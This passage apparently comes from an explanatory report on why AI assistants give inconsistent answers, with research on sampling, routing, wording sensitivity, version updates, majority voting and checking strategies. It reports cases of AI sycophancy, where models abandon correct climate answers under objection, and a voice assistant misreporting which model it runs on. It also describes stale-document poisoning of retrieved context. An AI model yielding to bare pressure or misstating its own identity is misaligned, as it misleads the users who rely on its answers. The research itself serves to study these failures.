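Microsoft also offers a seed for the models it hosts, but warns that replies, especially long ones, can vary even when the seed and the server code match. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, states that the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, but that a model update may end this. Anthropic, by contrast, removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7, as OpenRouter notes, and accepts only a temperature of 1 for Claude Fable 5. Developers therefore cannot turn off sampling in Fable 5, so batch-invariant servers alone would not make its answers repeat.

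### Memory and custom instructions

Even a perfectly deterministic model can answer the same question differently, because the question is only part of the input. The assistant may add saved memories, as in the earlier example of the client's old deadline. It may also add custom instructions, which a user writes once and the app applies to every chat. An accountant whose instructions mention clients in Scotland, where income tax bands differ from those in England, could get a different tax figure than a colleague who typed the same words. An instruction to keep answers short could lead the assistant to omit a warning that a rule may have changed.

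OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe more differences of this kind. ChatGPT can draw on memories from all of a user's chats in some projects, but only on conversations within the project in others. Since August it has also taken more account of the user's local time.

Two colleagues who want to compare answers can each open a temporary chat, which by default uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins. Since 27 August, users have been able to turn on personalisation when starting a temporary chat, so both colleagues should check that it is off. This removes differences in personal context, but their answers can still differ because of sampling.

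### Requests that go to a different model

The same prompt can also go to different models. Since October, ordinary ChatGPT chats have used GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. A partner on Plus and a trainee on Free can therefore get answers from different models, though both are using ChatGPT. OpenAI removed one source of variation in September, when ChatGPT stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from its fast mode to its reasoning mode, although it can still switch for safety purposes.

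Developers can run into a similar problem when a model is updated. OpenAI lets them request "chat-latest", which refers to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company pointed the name at a newer version on 24 November and will keep updating it. A program that sends an identical request before and after such an update gets its answers from two different models.

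Anthropic redirects some requests to an older model because of their subject. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. Anthropic reported that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests and that they flag most questions about biology and chemistry. A pharmacist would therefore have far more requests redirected than an accountant. If the classifiers also take earlier messages into account, the same question may be redirected in one conversation but not in another.

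On its cloud service, Amazon lists both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as models that can take over a request Fable 5.1 has refused. Two firms that build software on Fable 5.1 could therefore send the same refused question to different substitutes.

Speaking a question instead of typing it can change the model too. In April 2026, Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version, and that voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. OpenAI replaced the system in July with GPT-Live. Willison reported at the time that GPT-Live passes harder questions to a stronger model in the background, which was GPT-5.5 at launch.

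*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". Voice mode answered three, although there are four, and repeated the answer after spelling the word out several times. It also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used the older GPT-Live-1, which could delegate to more powerful models but had not done so in this conversation.

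Four days before Husk posted the video, OpenAI announced that voice mode could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. But voice mode may not pass on a question that looks easy, and it did not do so in the video even after Husk objected repeatedly. As with the decision to search, it may delegate on one run and not on the next, although a single video cannot show how often. Users cannot reliably find out which model is answering by asking, since the assistant in the video named the wrong one.

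### What determinism cannot fix

Deterministic inference repeats an answer whether it is right or wrong. Moving from a temperature of 1 to zero raises the share of correct answers from 55% to 100% if the driver is an employee, but lowers it from 45% to zero if the driver is self-employed. In the second case, ten identical answers would look more trustworthy than a five-five split, but all ten would be wrong. OpenAI's guide to the seed setting cautions that the setting does not guarantee the quality of the output.

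*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for keeping the variation in a model's answers rather than aiming for deterministic inference. The variation is informative in a case like this one, because a split between "employee" and "self-employed" would show the accountant that the question is close. But a regulator or court examining how a firm reached its advice may need the exact answer to be reproducible. Seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode meets both needs, since a firm can vary the seed to see the spread of answers and record each seed to reproduce any of them.

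Determinism also applies only to identical input, and two colleagues rarely phrase a question the same way. Suppose the model scores "an employee" at 2.0 and "self-employed" at 1.8 for the first colleague's wording, and the reverse for the second's. Their answers will differ about half the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at temperature zero. At zero, a colleague who checks by asking again in the same words will get the same answer.

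## Conflicting answers across runs, wordings, challenges and versions

Suppose two programmers ask ChatGPT whether their software can make OpenAI's models reason for longer before answering. ChatGPT tells one that this is impossible and the other that it only requires a different interface. The programmers used slightly different words, their accounts have different custom instructions, and one of them had already been discussing the project in the same chat. Random sampling alone could also explain the conflict. A single pair of answers can't show which of these caused it.

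Researchers test the consistency of a model's answers by changing one thing at a time. They send an identical prompt repeatedly to measure run-to-run consistency. They reword the prompt without changing its meaning to measure prompt robustness, or how well performance holds up under rewording. They can also dispute a correct answer in the same conversation to see whether the model abandons it, or send the same prompt to an old and a new version of a model. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

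### Legal questions asked many times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three leading models of 2024 to decide 500 hard cases from US federal appeals courts. In each case, one of the three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one of arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Each model received every question 20 times at temperature zero and had to choose which party should win.

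A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 replies did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

Two colleagues who each asked a question once would get opposite answers less often than these figures suggest. If 19 of the 20 replies favour one party, only 10% of the pairs of replies conflict. If the replies split evenly, 53% of the pairs conflict. For GPT-4o, the chance that two runs of a question from this set conflict is therefore between about 4% and 23%. It is probably nearer 4%, because GPT-4o's replies were nearly unanimous on a disproportionate number of its unstable questions.

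A legal expert compared opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments. In a case about limits on commercial speech, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers on that point varied between runs. A lawyer who read only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the next run might favour the other side.

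Judges had disagreed about these cases too, so the models are probably more stable on ordinary questions. But difficulty explains only part of the instability. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and most of the other questions made only one or two models unstable. Stable answers were not necessarily accurate. Claude named the same winner all 20 times on nearly 90% of the questions, but its answers agreed with the court only 53% of the time.

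National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes about 12,000 tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, with settings meant to maximize consistency. The table shows the range of consistency across the four models.

| Type of task | Simpler tasks | More complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
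| Legal analysis of new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Legal research with citations | 21–75% | Below 26% |

As the article points out, the models were most consistent at recalling rules, where lawyers need the least help. But the low figures don't measure how often the legal conclusion changed, because two replies counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. If one reply rejects a non-compete clause because it lasts too long and another because it covers too large an area, they count as inconsistent, although the client would get the same advice.

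The article recommends breaking a long task into shorter prompts because the models were more consistent on the simpler tasks. That comparison does not show that splitting works, because a shorter answer has fewer parts that can differ. If each of four parts of an analysis matches 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole analysis matches only 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). Asking for the four parts separately would raise that figure only if it made each part more consistent.

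More recent models still change their answers, even on simpler questions. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of contracts, each with the same 17 statements to check. A model must say whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, so any change of answer is a change of conclusion. In 12 identical requests about each of 30 statements, Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated its answer every time for all 30, Claude Sonnet 5 for 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24. These results look better than those of the 2024 models, but reading a contract is also easier than deciding a case that divided the judges.

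The problem extends beyond law. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* reports a test in which a chatbot judged scientific statements ten times each. In 2025, it gave the same verdict all ten times for 73% of the statements. It also tended to agree with the statements and correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported ones, so some of its consistent verdicts were probably wrong.

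### Changed wording and changed conclusions

Some studies count any difference in the text as a different answer. *Place Matters* (2025) sent each of its legal queries ten times to models from 2024, at temperature zero, and recorded how many replies were identical word for word. This is a strict test of whether a model gives exactly the same reply each time, but it counts two wordings of the same advice as a disagreement.

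A total score has the opposite weakness, since it can stay the same while many conclusions change. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times on the same exam questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. With a given prompt, no model's score varied by more than 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the ranking of the models was not an accident of one run, but much weaker evidence that individual answers stayed the same.

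*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) examined both the scores and the individual answers of nine open models from 2024. One of its tests was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. Each model ran five times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, varied by only 2.3 points, but the model gave the same answer on all five runs for 38% of the questions. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B did so for 73%.

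However, model size alone did not predict consistency. The smallest model, Qwen2 7B, gave matching answers in 92.5% of pairs of runs, although its accuracy was low. Consistency depended more on the difficulty of the question. On a set of mathematics problems, 85% of answers to the easiest problems were the same on every run, compared with 30% for the hardest.

### Rewording the instructions

SCORE also tests prompt robustness by keeping each question the same and changing the instructions around it. Nalbandyan and colleagues used ten versions of the instructions, which they had not designed to help or hinder the models. For example, when asked whose portrait was on the $500 bill, Llama 3.1 70B chose William McKinley, the correct answer, under one set of instructions and Benjamin Franklin under another.

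Across MMLU-Pro, the gap between a model's scores with the best and worst instructions ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points, according to the results section, though the abstract gives a maximum of 10%. Either maximum is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. The order of the answer options had a similar effect. Depending on the order, Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller 70B version could score almost the same, at 70.5% and 69.5%, or far apart, at 75% and 63%.

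The instructions differed in more than wording, though. Some encouraged the model to reason step by step, which changes how it works, and others did not. The researchers left one version out of their analysis because it sharply lowered scores on both multiple-choice tests. That version told the model to reply with only one letter, which may have kept it from reasoning before it answered.

When an answer changes after a rewording, the new wording may not be the cause, because the model might have changed its answer even if asked the old wording again. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in which Qwen 3.5 4B changed nine of its 90 answers when it could see the other statements about a contract alongside the one it was asked about. Those nine answers concerned six statements, and the model had also given varying answers on all six when the request was unchanged.

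They therefore compared 12 identical requests with 12 requests in four layouts. One layout showed the model only the statement being tested. Another showed all 17 statements but asked about only one. The other two asked about all 17, with the statement being tested either first or last. The table shows how many of the 30 statements got the same answer all 12 times.

| Model | Identical requests | Four layouts |
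|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 22 |

Sonnet's drop of 20 percentage points is the largest, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 37 points. Its average accuracy was slightly higher with the varied layouts, so the total score did not show that more answers had become unstable.

A question's position in a list can affect the answer, which matters in ordinary work such as when a lawyer sends a checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when a statement moved from the top of the requested list to the bottom, 12 from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Depending on the model, asking for all 17 answers at once produced between one fewer and six more correct answers out of 90 than asking for one, so asking for many answers together was not harmful in itself.

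Translating a question changes its wording more drastically. UNESCO and University College London tested AI models on climate science for their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in every language, about one in ten answers must have gone from right in English to wrong in Swahili. The total number of conflicts was probably higher, because some answers may have gone from wrong to right. This part of the study covered five models, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), so other models may handle these languages better or worse.

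### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose option F on a multiple-choice question is McKinley, and a model finishes with "The best answer is F" under one set of instructions and "So it was McKinley" under another. A person would accept both, but a program that looks only for a letter marks the second one wrong, so the model's score falls although its answer has not changed.

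This criticism may partly apply to SCORE. Nalbandyan and colleagues extracted a letter from each reply to a multiple-choice question, so an unusual reply could have counted as a mistake. For the mathematics problems, they used software that recognises equivalent expressions, which removes one common source of error. Scores on these problems varied less, but still by 2 to 8 points. Part of the variation on the other tests may therefore come from scoring, although mathematics differs from multiple choice in other ways too.

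The contract results are harder to attribute to scoring. In the comparison of identical and varied requests, all 2,880 replies contained a valid label, so a scoring program could not have mistaken an odd format for a different conclusion. At least these models, then, are somewhat sensitive to the form of a request. The change in overall accuracy is a poor measure of that sensitivity, because strict scoring can exaggerate it and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

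### Disputing a correct answer

For the UNESCO and University College London report, researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues, every model gave way at some point, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. This tendency to agree with the user is usually called sycophancy.

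About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. InternetUA reports a total fall in accuracy of 31 to 35 percentage points. If that fall came entirely from models abandoning correct answers, the first objection overturned about a quarter of all answers, which is still a lot for an objection that gives no reason, such as "I don't think that's right".

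Changing an answer after an objection is not always a fault, because the user may be right. A test that challenges only correct answers can't show whether a model would also give up wrong ones, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Researchers would have to dispute right and wrong answers in the same way to distinguish yielding to pressure from correcting an error.

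Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of two-option questions. When a user objects, it abandons a right answer with probability *r* and corrects a wrong one with probability *w*. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

If a model starts at 90% and switches 30% of the time whether it was right or wrong, its accuracy falls to 66%. If it abandons only 2% of its right answers and still corrects 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 91.2%. Objecting to every answer improves accuracy only if

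$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If users object to answers indiscriminately, a model that is 90% accurate has to be more than nine times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one for the objections to improve accuracy. The required ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate. Users usually have some reason to object, which makes the condition easier to meet, but a user with outdated knowledge will object to answers that are current.

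Whether a model changes its answer when challenged should also depend on what the user says. Bare disagreement adds no facts, while a claim to be a climate scientist adds a little, if it is true. Fabricated evidence is a harder test, because a model with no web search may be unable to tell an invented paper from a real one published after its cutoff. Changing an answer in response to such evidence is more understandable than changing it in response to a plain "no".

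In the tax deadline example, a model that answers 31 October from its training should change its answer when the accountant pastes in the July notice, but not merely because the accountant says the date sounds wrong. Gemini 3 wrongly dismissed genuine news articles that Karpathy showed it. A model trained only to resist pressure might make that mistake more often, so a good test would include true corrections as well as false ones.

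### Updates and pinned versions

An update can change a model's answers even when the prompt stays the same. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with the same sets of instructions. On MMLU-Pro, the newer version scored 6.6 points higher on average, so at least roughly 7% of the answers must have differed between the versions. The true share was probably much larger, because the difference in averages doesn't show how many answers went from right to wrong or from one wrong option to another.

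Testing each version separately for consistency would have missed the change. Llama 3's answers under different instructions matched in 72% of pairs, and Llama 3.1's matched in 70.8%. A new version can be about as consistent as its predecessor and still answer many questions differently from it.

Updates can also change how a model treats a contested subject. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, a scientist named Dessler says the third version of xAI's Grok promoted fringe climate views in a way earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked Grok about the shift, it replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. Dessler's observation is better evidence than Grok's explanation, but it does not show how often the same prompt would have produced these arguments before and after the update.

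Moving to another company's model can have a far larger effect. Rizner and Krzus, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five AI systems for advice on efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because paying damages costs less than keeping it. On identical cases, the systems' rates of recommending a breach differed by up to 96 percentage points, so at least one must have recommended it almost every time and another almost never. A firm that changed supplier could reverse its usual advice to clients without anyone deciding to.

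Developers can prevent unplanned updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by a name that always refers to the same version. A request for the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o should go to that version for as long as OpenAI offers it, while a request for "chat-latest" may go to a newer one. Pinning lets developers choose when to change models and test the change in advance.

Pinning a model version does not make its answers repeatable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used pinned versions of all three of their main models, and GPT-4o was unstable on 43% of the questions even with a fixed seed. A pinned model also remains as sensitive to wording and user pressure as it was at release. If the software around it searches the web, the pages it finds will keep changing.

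To judge what an update has changed, a firm has to run its own questions several times on both versions. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 10% of the questions, and a run of the old version disagrees with a run of the new one on 12%. Most of the differences between the versions would then be run-to-run variation. If the second figure were 30%, the update would clearly have changed many answers. The firm would still have to read the answers that changed, because neither figure shows which version is right.

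Some of those changes will be corrections. A model pinned in June 2026 will keep giving 31 October as the tax deadline unless the new date is in its context, while a later version may have learned 30 September. Pinning protects the firm from unexpected changes but also preserves outdated facts. When the provider withdraws the pinned version, the firm has to switch and gets all the accumulated changes at once.

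## What asking again can and cannot tell a user

The simplest way to check an assistant's answer is to ask again. If the two answers differ, users tend to conclude that at least one is wrong, which is sound when the question has one right answer. If the answers match, users tend to conclude that the answer is probably right, but that conclusion is much weaker.

### When answers differ

If an accountant asks the same question twice and gets 30 September, then 31 October, at least one date is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

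Answers to an open question can differ without any of them being wrong. An assistant asked several times how a client could reduce its tax bill may suggest a different sensible measure each time. Answers can also differ because the question leaves out an important detail. If an accountant asks for a date without saying what kind of client it is for, the assistant may assume a company in one run and answer 30 September, then assume a charity in another and answer 30 November. Both answers are right on their assumptions, and the user needs to add the missing detail.

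Even carefully checked questions can have this fault. Legal experts reviewed 1,042 questions for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). Among the ten multiple-choice questions that were hardest for the models, the researchers later classed one as ambiguous and one as a matter of contested doctrine. A third question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

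For a question with one right answer, disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two runs of the same prompt give the same answer. If answer *i* has a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of all runs, two independent runs both give it with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, so pairwise agreement is

$$A = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Accuracy on the question is the share of the right answer, *s*<sub>right</sub>. Its square is one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so

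$$s_{\text{right}}^2 \le A \quad\text{and therefore}\quad s_{\text{right}} \le \sqrt{A}$$

If an assistant gives three different answers to a question 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the rate of agreement is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and accuracy is at most the square root of that, about 73%. Knowing the shares gives a slightly tighter limit of 70%, because accuracy can't exceed the largest share. The square root is useful when only the rate of agreement is known, for example when a firm has compared pairs of colleagues' answers. It also works for averages over many questions, so if pairs match 81% of the time on average, average accuracy is at most 90%.

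Agreement between repeated answers sets no lower limit on accuracy. In the same example, accuracy is 10% if the rarest answer is right and zero if none of the answers is.

### When answers repeat

A repeated answer is good evidence only if wrong answers tend to vary. Suppose each run is right with probability *p*, and two wrong answers match with probability *c*. When two independent runs agree, the chance that they are right is

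$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2c}$$

If a user asks a question twice and each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, two matching answers have a 98% chance of being right if wrong answers match only 5% of the time, 82% if they match half the time, and 69% if they always match.

Asking again is particularly unhelpful when the model's knowledge is out of date. If the model learned only the old tax deadline and doesn't search, *p* is zero for that question, and a hundred matching answers are no better than one. An arithmetic slip can produce many different wrong numbers, but an outdated rule usually has one well-documented old version that every run can repeat.

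Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied such errors in six small open models, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Llama 2, for example, named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The researchers measured the models' uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones, but there was a lot of overlap. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. The researchers detected outdated facts much better by reading the models' internal activity, which a chat user cannot do.

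Models also repeat errors that don't come from outdated information. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gave at temperature zero and then repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many that repeated. So as models improve, asking again may reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

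Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five tests with reasoning on and off. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the match rate among wrong answers rose from 30% to 49%. If *p* stayed at 60%, that would lower the chance that two matching answers are right from 88% to 82%. But reasoning also led the models to give fewer wrong answers, so their matching answers were not necessarily less reliable.

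### How accurate consistent answers are

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted it as consistent if at least nine answers matched. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge, and MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. The table shows some of the results at a temperature of 0.3.

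| Model | Test | Accuracy on all questions | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| MedLlama3 v20 | Medical | 73.6% | 96% | 75% |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Medical | 32.1% | 79% | 29% |

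Consistency was a useful filter for the small Llama model on general knowledge. The 70B model answered almost every question consistently, so the filter removed very few answers, and 19% of the consistent answers were wrong. The two weakest models on the medical test did slightly worse on the questions they answered consistently than on the test as a whole.

A higher temperature made consistency a stricter filter. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, the share of general questions with consistent answers fell from 53% to 11%, but accuracy on those questions rose from 81% to 94%. Most models showed no such gain on the medical test. The researchers also warn that models may have memorised some test questions, in which case correct answers would be less consistent on new ones. All of these models are far weaker than current ones.

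Stronger models can also be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of cases on GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with ten runs of each question, 36% of answers this consistent from Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong, as were 20% from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

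Ordinary work questions are easier, so these error rates are probably much higher than a typical user would see. Some GPQA questions may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Ding found that higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and test, but the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, which makes agreement a weak sign of accuracy.

### Majority voting and semantic entropy

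Researchers use majority voting, also called self-consistency, to improve accuracy. Software samples many solutions and returns the most common answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) dates the method to 2022. Voting makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether or not that answer is right. If each run is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, a vote of three independent runs is right 65% of the time and a vote of nine is right 73% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of nine is right 27% of the time.

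*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this harm was common when small models answered GPQA questions. Althoubi reports it on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. Agreement among a few samples did not predict which questions would be affected. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

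Extra votes add little when runs share a cause of error. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between voters, a thousand votes are worth only about ten independent ones.

Semantic entropy uses repeated answers to flag likely errors instead of choosing an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues with showing that it can detect some kinds of false answer. The software groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates

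$$H = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is now the share of answers with meaning *i*. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, and shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give about 0.80. *HalluScan* (2026) treats a high value as a sign of uncertainty and possible error.

Low semantic entropy is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an error that every run repeats also has zero entropy. In one test by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied between runs, but only 46% of the time when the errors repeated, which is no better than guessing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its false answers. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, semantic entropy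 could barely separate facts that had changed from facts that had not, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

### Retrying until an answer looks right

A user can also reject an answer that looks wrong and try again until one seems acceptable. Suppose each run is right with probability *p*. The user always accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and otherwise asks again. The user rejects an answer with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), so the chance of ending with a right answer is

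$$p + (1-p)(1-f)p + [(1-p)(1-f)]^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table shows the result for an assistant that is right 60% of the time.

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer (*f*) | Chance of ending with a right answer | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 60% | 1 |

Retrying therefore helps only a user who can tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who accepts every answer stops at the first one, which is right 60% of the time.

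A user with outdated knowledge can even make things worse. If the user accepts right answers with probability *g* instead of always, the formula becomes

$$\frac{pg}{pg+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose an accountant remembers an old deadline of 31 October and keeps asking the assistant until it gives a date the accountant accepts. The accountant always accepts 31 October, but accepts the correct date, 30 September, only half the time. If the assistant gives the correct date on 60% of runs and the old one on the rest, the accountant will end with the correct date only 43% of the time. Retrying helps when a user is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and does harm when the user is more likely to accept a wrong one.

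Some evidence suggests that people are poor at this kind of judgement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants received no feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Across the experiments, they found only limited evidence that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. The researchers had chosen questions that people found difficult, so professionals may do better in their own field.

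Doctors did somewhat better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Those who had answered a case correctly on their own resisted wrong advice from the model 65% of the time, which corresponds to an *f* of about 35%. A user who asks because they don't know the answer will probably accept wrong answers more often.

Automatic checks have the same weakness. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. Some faulty programs passed, and no number of retries could remove that risk. When the researchers penalized accepting faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they ignored the computation each attempt used. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be hard, and programs that passed on hard tasks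 were more likely to be faulty.

The retry formula assumes that runs are independent and that *p* and *f* stay the same. If the user asks again in the same chat, the model's input includes its earlier answer and the user's objection, so a new chat is closer to an independent run. *f* may also change, because an answer that looked doubtful at first can seem more convincing the third time.

How much asking again helps also depends on whether the assistant's errors change between runs. If the assistant is right on 60% of runs of each question, a user with an *f* of 50% ends up with the right answer 75% of the time. If it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, the same user stays at 60%, because the wrong answers never change. Retrying is therefore more likely to help with the assistant that searches on some runs and is right on 63% of them than with one that always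 repeats an old deadline.

### Rewording, another model or a dated source

Asking again in the same words can reveal an error that varies by chance, but not one that the wording itself causes. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models correct some errors when a user rewords the question, but repeat others however the user asks. Ding found errors of both kinds. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of questions, so some of its apparent confidence came from the position of an option. But for 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them, though the students wrote their own prompts. Rewording is therefore a better check than repetition, as long as the new wording doesn't suggest an answer. But rewording can't supply a fact the model never learned, unless it prompts a search.

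Asking a second model may well reveal the first one's error, but if both are wrong, they may well give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B got consistently wrong. In the Colombian test, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions Llama got right, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong. With three wrong options, some of the matches in the Colombian test would also happen by chance.

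For 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* also found no clear advantage in combining two models over using the more accurate one alone. A second model is therefore more useful for finding answers that need checking than for deciding which answer is right.

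Asking another model is a particularly poor way to check a recent change, because models from different companies often have similar cutoffs. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling on job protection, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to the models' cutoffs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both have cutoffs before July 2026, so without a search both would probably give the accountant the old deadline.

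Asking for a dated source is the best check for such a change because it can bring in information the model never learned, but the model may still rely on an outdated source. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. A single outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the models were not told to follow it. In a stress test with the much stronger GPT-5.5, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

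For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old document and changed only the date of the question, from when the document still applied to when it no longer did. The models adjusted their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases. A user should therefore ask when the source was published, whether anything has replaced the rule, and when the replacement took effect.

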